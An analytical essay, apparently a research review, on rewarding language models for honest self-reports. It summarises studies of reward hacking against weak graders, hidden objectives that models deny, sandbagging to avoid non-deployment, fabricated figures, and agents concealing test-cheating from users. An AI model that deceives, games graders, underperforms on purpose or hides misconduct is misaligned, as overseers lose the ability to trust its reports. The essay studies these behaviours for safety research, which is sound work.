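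Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a lie that passes, though they don't claim that their grader is hard to fool. In their example, a model facing a hard programming problem earns more by exploiting a weakness in the grader, which works half the time, than by writing a real solution, which has a 10 per cent chance of passing.

Now the model has to report what it did. If a denial also fools the grader half the time, admitting the trick earns more as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time. That seems likely, because the model can point to the line where it cheated, and the grader only has to check that line instead of searching the whole solution for faults.

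The argument depends on a comparison. Let a be the chance that the grader credits a true admission and d the chance that it credits a false denial. Honesty pays when a is greater than d. For an agent that admits its tricks 20 per cent of the time, the policy-gradient formula puts the push on its tendency to admit them at 0.2 × 0.8 × (a − d). With some invented figures:

| What the agent could admit | a | d | Push |
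|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote the expected outputs into the code | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.064 |
| The same, but its denials are very convincing | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.008 |
| It has a doubt that the grader can't check | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.016 |

So the argument is strongest for deliberate misbehaviour that leaves evidence. Barak and colleagues similarly write that more egregious misbehaviour should be easier to prove. The argument is much weaker for soft information, such as a sense that some step in a proof doesn't follow. In those cases the grader can reward only an account it finds convincing, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

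### What OpenAI found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write these reports. It then tested the model on tasks that differed from those used in training and were meant to provoke hallucination, cheating, scheming and failures to follow instructions. Averaged across the tests, the model broke its instructions and didn't admit it in the report 4.4 per cent of the time.

That figure is a share of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so it isn't the rate at which the model hides misbehaviour. The same figure would mean that the model confessed to 89 per cent of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40 per cent of responses, but to only 56 per cent if it misbehaved in 10 per cent. The figure also leaves out false confessions.

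In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the reports. One task asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing the required number in brackets after each sentence. The first sentence of one letter ends with "(12)" but has 11 words.

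As training went on, the grader got worse at spotting letters that broke the rule. The same weak grader also graded the reports, but those got better, and eventually the model being trained confessed nearly every time it had broken the rule. Barak and colleagues think this is because even a poor grader can confirm a miscount once someone points to the sentence.

This is the best evidence for their argument, though it comes from a favourable case, since anyone can count the words. The researchers also did not train a control copy, one trained against the weak grader but not rewarded for its reports. They expect such a copy would have confessed at a constant rate. But a model might get better at recognising a trick as it learns to use it, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without the reward.

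The word-count result also held, in a limited form, for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Its reports became more truthful over 100 steps of training, while most of its answers still contained false word counts. However, the prompt had asked for the counts, so the model may have been confused rather than cheating. A program that counted the words also scored the reports, so we can't tell from this result whether a fallible grader is enough. The model stayed honest when warned that failed answers would count against it, but when told to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3 per cent of its failures.

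### Whether training made the model more honest

Barak and colleagues later compared reports before and after a newer round of training. They told a separate judge which misbehaviour each test was designed to provoke, and the judge sorted the reports by how they dealt with it. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failed objective and less likely to write that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened.

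The reports therefore became more accurate, but it's unclear whether the model became more honest. Even without this training, GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its reports. If the model wasn't hiding anything, the training had no lies to correct. It may instead have taught the model to examine its work more carefully, or to write longer reports, which the training grader tended to score higher.

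The researchers accept that the gain may come from greater thoroughness, though they don't rule out greater honesty. They doubt that the model merely learned what the grader rewarded, because the judge in the tests had different instructions and looked for one specific misbehaviour. They also argue that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the right answer is close to being honest. This seems fair for a user who wants to know about empty files. The difference between thoroughness and honesty matters more to someone who fears that a model will conceal things on purpose, because a thorough model can still do that.

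One test showed an apparent decline. The model was told that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to answer badly. After training, the model often admitted the wrong answers in its reports but did not explain that it had given them to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these borderline cases. But an overseer most needs to know the reason, since wrong answers alone could be honest mistakes.

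### Correcting a model that lies

A better test of honesty training starts with a model that lies when asked about its work. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 ordinary jobs, such as booking travel for conference visitors, along with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. The researchers told the model to keep the objective confidential, and when questioned afterwards, it denied having one.

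The researchers then trained the model on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it was honest when asked whether its answer was true. None of the conversations mentioned hidden objectives. Yet the trained model almost always admitted to a hidden objective when it had one, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1 per cent of the runs when it did not. By asking a fixed series of questions, the researchers recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

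The model still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. It became less likely to follow the system's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, with the rate falling from 72 to 61 per cent, and this may have helped it break the order to keep quiet. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause. They also note that models might not be able to describe objectives acquired in training rather than from a prompt.

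Two variations help explain when such training works. In the first, the researchers supplied the wrong answers as part of the conversation and trained the model only on its admissions. Almost all the benefit disappeared. GPT-4.1 could already say whether an answer was true 99 per cent of the time, so there was little to correct. In the second, they trained the model to give wrong answers without the admissions, and that figure fell to 72 per cent. The full method thus made the model less honest and then corrected this, and the correction spread to the hidden objectives.

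The other variation used expert-level questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to admit that those answers were false made it hardly any more honest about its objectives, but much of the benefit returned when the researchers trained it to insist that the answers were true, as it apparently believed.

Li and colleagues' result suggests that candour about secrets depends on training reports to match what the model believes. A scoring rule instead trains the model's confidence against the truth, which teaches it to doubt answers it was wrongly sure of. One method may therefore not produce both honesty and accurate confidence. The evidence covers only one model trained on examples, so training with a reward might work differently. But a developer should probably not assume that penalising a model for mistakes it failed to notice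 will make it more willing to disclose the ones it did notice.

### Whether the report needs a channel of its own

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared many such techniques on Claude models that lied in five situations. Two situations put ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 under pressure to give false answers. In the other three, the researchers had trained the model to lie or underperform. One of these trained models could read and follow instructions written in a simple cipher, but denied knowing of any. None of the techniques could use examples from the test situations.

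On average, the models gave honest replies to 27 per cent of the questions. The researchers raised this to 52 per cent by training them on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, and to 65 per cent by also prompting them to be honest. More elaborate methods, including probes and direct changes to the models' activations, did worse.

One of those methods resembles confessions. The researchers trained the model to be honest in a special mode, marked by a label in the prompt. They hoped the model would keep its knowledge in that mode but not its tendency to lie. The method did no better than general honesty training. The model still sometimes lied in the special mode, and the training also made its ordinary replies more honest. Giving the mode a strange formal style, or training the model to lie in its ordinary replies, failed to separate the special mode from the ordinary replies.

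This is evidence against the idea that a separate channel will be free of whatever makes the main answer dishonest. It doesn't show that confessions fail, because Wang and colleagues trained on example replies, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's control was a model trained without any reports, so the comparison can't show whether the separate channel matters. To test that, OpenAI would need to train a second copy with the same honesty reward for answering an ordinary follow-up question.

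Another way to separate the report from the answer is to train extra weights to produce it. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added an adapter, a small set of weights that developers can switch on and off. The model writes its answer with the adapter off, exactly as it did before, then reviews that answer with the adapter on. Training the adapter can't affect the answers, so developers can make the reviews as cautious as they like.

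They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model and never to admit it. One such quirk was giving higher scores to responses that included irrelevant population figures. Half of the responses in the test exploited a quirk.

| Who reviews the response | Exploits caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
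| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter on throughout | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The model with the adapter on only after the response | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The adapter did almost as well when the researchers left everything related to reward hacking out of its training. Its reviews also often named the invented quirks, which an outsider couldn't have known about.

Dietz and colleagues see this as evidence that the reviewer draws on the model's hidden knowledge. The evidence is good for knowledge stored in the model's weights, but weaker for what happened while the model wrote a particular response. In the best version, the adapter is on while the model rereads the response, so the reviewer has no access to the original activations. The version with that access caught fewer exploits. The ordinary Llama model also had no training in writing reviews, which accounts for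 some unknown part of the gap. Knowing the coding agent's general habits would help the user, but the user also wants to know what the agent was unsure of in this patch.

### When the model doesn't know it is wrong

OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore fail most often when a user most needs them. The finding is reassuring about deception, but it doesn't show that models will reliably report uncertainty.

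A grader can also discourage a model from reporting a doubt that it does have. Suppose the coding agent thinks there is some chance that its patch mishandles empty files, and the grader credits its verdict with these probabilities:

| What is true | Report admits a failure | Report claims success |
|---|---|---|
| The patch fails | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The patch works | 0.3 | 0.95 |

An agent that is certain it succeeded or failed earns the most by telling the truth. But an agent that puts the chance of failure at 40 per cent expects a reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 for admitting failure and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77 for claiming success. Admitting failure has the higher expected reward only if the agent thinks the chance of failure is above 62 per cent. A 40 per cent doubt therefore goes unreported, much as it does in a graded exam answer.

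A separate field for uncertainties could keep AI systems reporting them, if the grader gives enough credit for what appears there. On tasks with hidden tests, a developer could do better by asking the system how likely it is to have met each objective and grading those probabilities with the Brier score.

Sometimes a model could discover its mistake but doesn't check. When a prompt told small open models to number every word before reporting on the word-count task, most of their incorrect confessions disappeared. Larger models more often counted without being told. The small models had failed to check their work rather than hidden what they knew. This supports giving the coding agent tools and time while it writes its report.

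Invented facts may be harder to catch with a separate report than other misbehaviour. Dietz and colleagues' reviewers handled most kinds of misbehaviour that they hadn't seen in training, but did very badly at spotting made-up statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model exploiting a reward represents internally that it is doing so, whereas a model that makes up a figure may have no internal signal that the figure is false. If so, rewarding honesty won't produce a warning. However, the reviewers did better when trained specifically on such cases, which suggests that some usable signal exists.

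### Admissions of things that never happened

How often the grader credits false admissions also matters. If it finds them plausible and credits 80 per cent of them instead of 30, the agent in the example does best to admit a failure whenever it thinks the chance of one is above 27 per cent. It would then admit to many faults that its patches don't have.

OpenAI's model shows little sign of this so far, though in some tests it confessed slightly more often after training to things it hadn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) found such confessions when it asked Llama 3.3 70B about habits nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. Llama confessed to four of these habits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent.

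False confessions can be detailed too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an example in which a control model with no hidden goal described specific, sinister-sounding aims. The details came largely from the wording of the question. Unless it can check the details, a grader that rewards specific evidence could easily score a confession like this higher than a truthful "I found nothing wrong".

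As with needless warnings, even a low rate of false admissions is a burden when misbehaviour is rare. If one response in a hundred exploited the reward, only about 17 per cent of the flags from Dietz and colleagues' reviewer would be correct.

### Questions nobody asked

The report's form helps the model by making it go through its instructions one at a time, but it also limits what the model reports. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what it is asked about but not to problems nobody thought to ask about. They see a model's chain of thought as better suited to revealing those problems.

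The wording of a question affects how much a model reveals, even about a problem the researchers already know about. Li and colleagues got their model to reveal the most by starting with a multiple-choice question and asking open questions afterwards. When they left out the multiple-choice question and asked more openly what its secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Developers who don't know what they are looking for can't choose the best question in advance.

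Barak and colleagues also gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought or both, and measured how well it detected properties of the main model's behaviour. In many cases it did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases the confession helped. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions, because in several tests the monitor had to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't necessarily misconduct.

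Confessions may become more valuable if chains of thought become less informative, as Astra's already has. OpenAI's model confessed even when it had answered without a chain of thought. However, a developer can't assume that confessions won't become less informative too, since the same weights produce both confessions and chains of thought.

Further training can also weaken the habit of confessing. *AuditBench* (2026) gave each of several versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to admit it. They then confessed less often, even when asked new questions. No developer would deliberately do this to a released model, but rewarding reassuring answers to users' questions might have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both those answers and the confessions.

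### The answer the user sees

Rewarding the report doesn't change the reward for the answer. The coding agent can still hand over its patch with a confident summary, then list its doubts in a report that the user never sees. OpenAI found similar cases, in which the model admitted misbehaviour in the report but hid it in the answer. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to monitor and diagnose models, not to prevent bad behaviour.

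Agents sometimes leave things out of their ordinary messages. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents based on five models cheated on tests that conflicted with their instructions. In 97 per cent of the episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. It told the user at least part of the truth in 55 per cent, and knew about the conflict but didn't disclose it in 34 per cent. A reward for honest reports could draw out information that the agent has but hasn't given the user.

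A separate report would help only if someone asked for it and read it. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an OpenAI model that failed to find earnings figures for a California county, made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. A user who received only that answer would have had no warning that the figures were made up.

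The developer could attach the report to every answer, but for a small patch, a list of every instruction and how well the agent followed it would be tedious to read. A short note with the failed objectives and main uncertainties would be more useful. The developer would also have to exclude users' ratings from the reward for the note. Otherwise, if users preferred notes that reported no problems, the agent would again be penalized for admitting them.

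Changing the reward for the answer is the more direct remedy. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training on checkable rewards teaches a model to make claims it can't support. It offers a way to test, before training, whether a reward will cause this, and a training schedule that avoids the problem. The experiments cover only small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school maths. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and report improvements that extended beyond the subjects used in training.

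The two approaches could help each other. Wang and colleagues found that training a special honest mode also made the model's ordinary replies more honest. If rewarding confessions has the same effect, the agent might start mentioning empty files in its summary without being rewarded for it. OpenAI could measure this by comparing its confession-trained model's answers with the control's.
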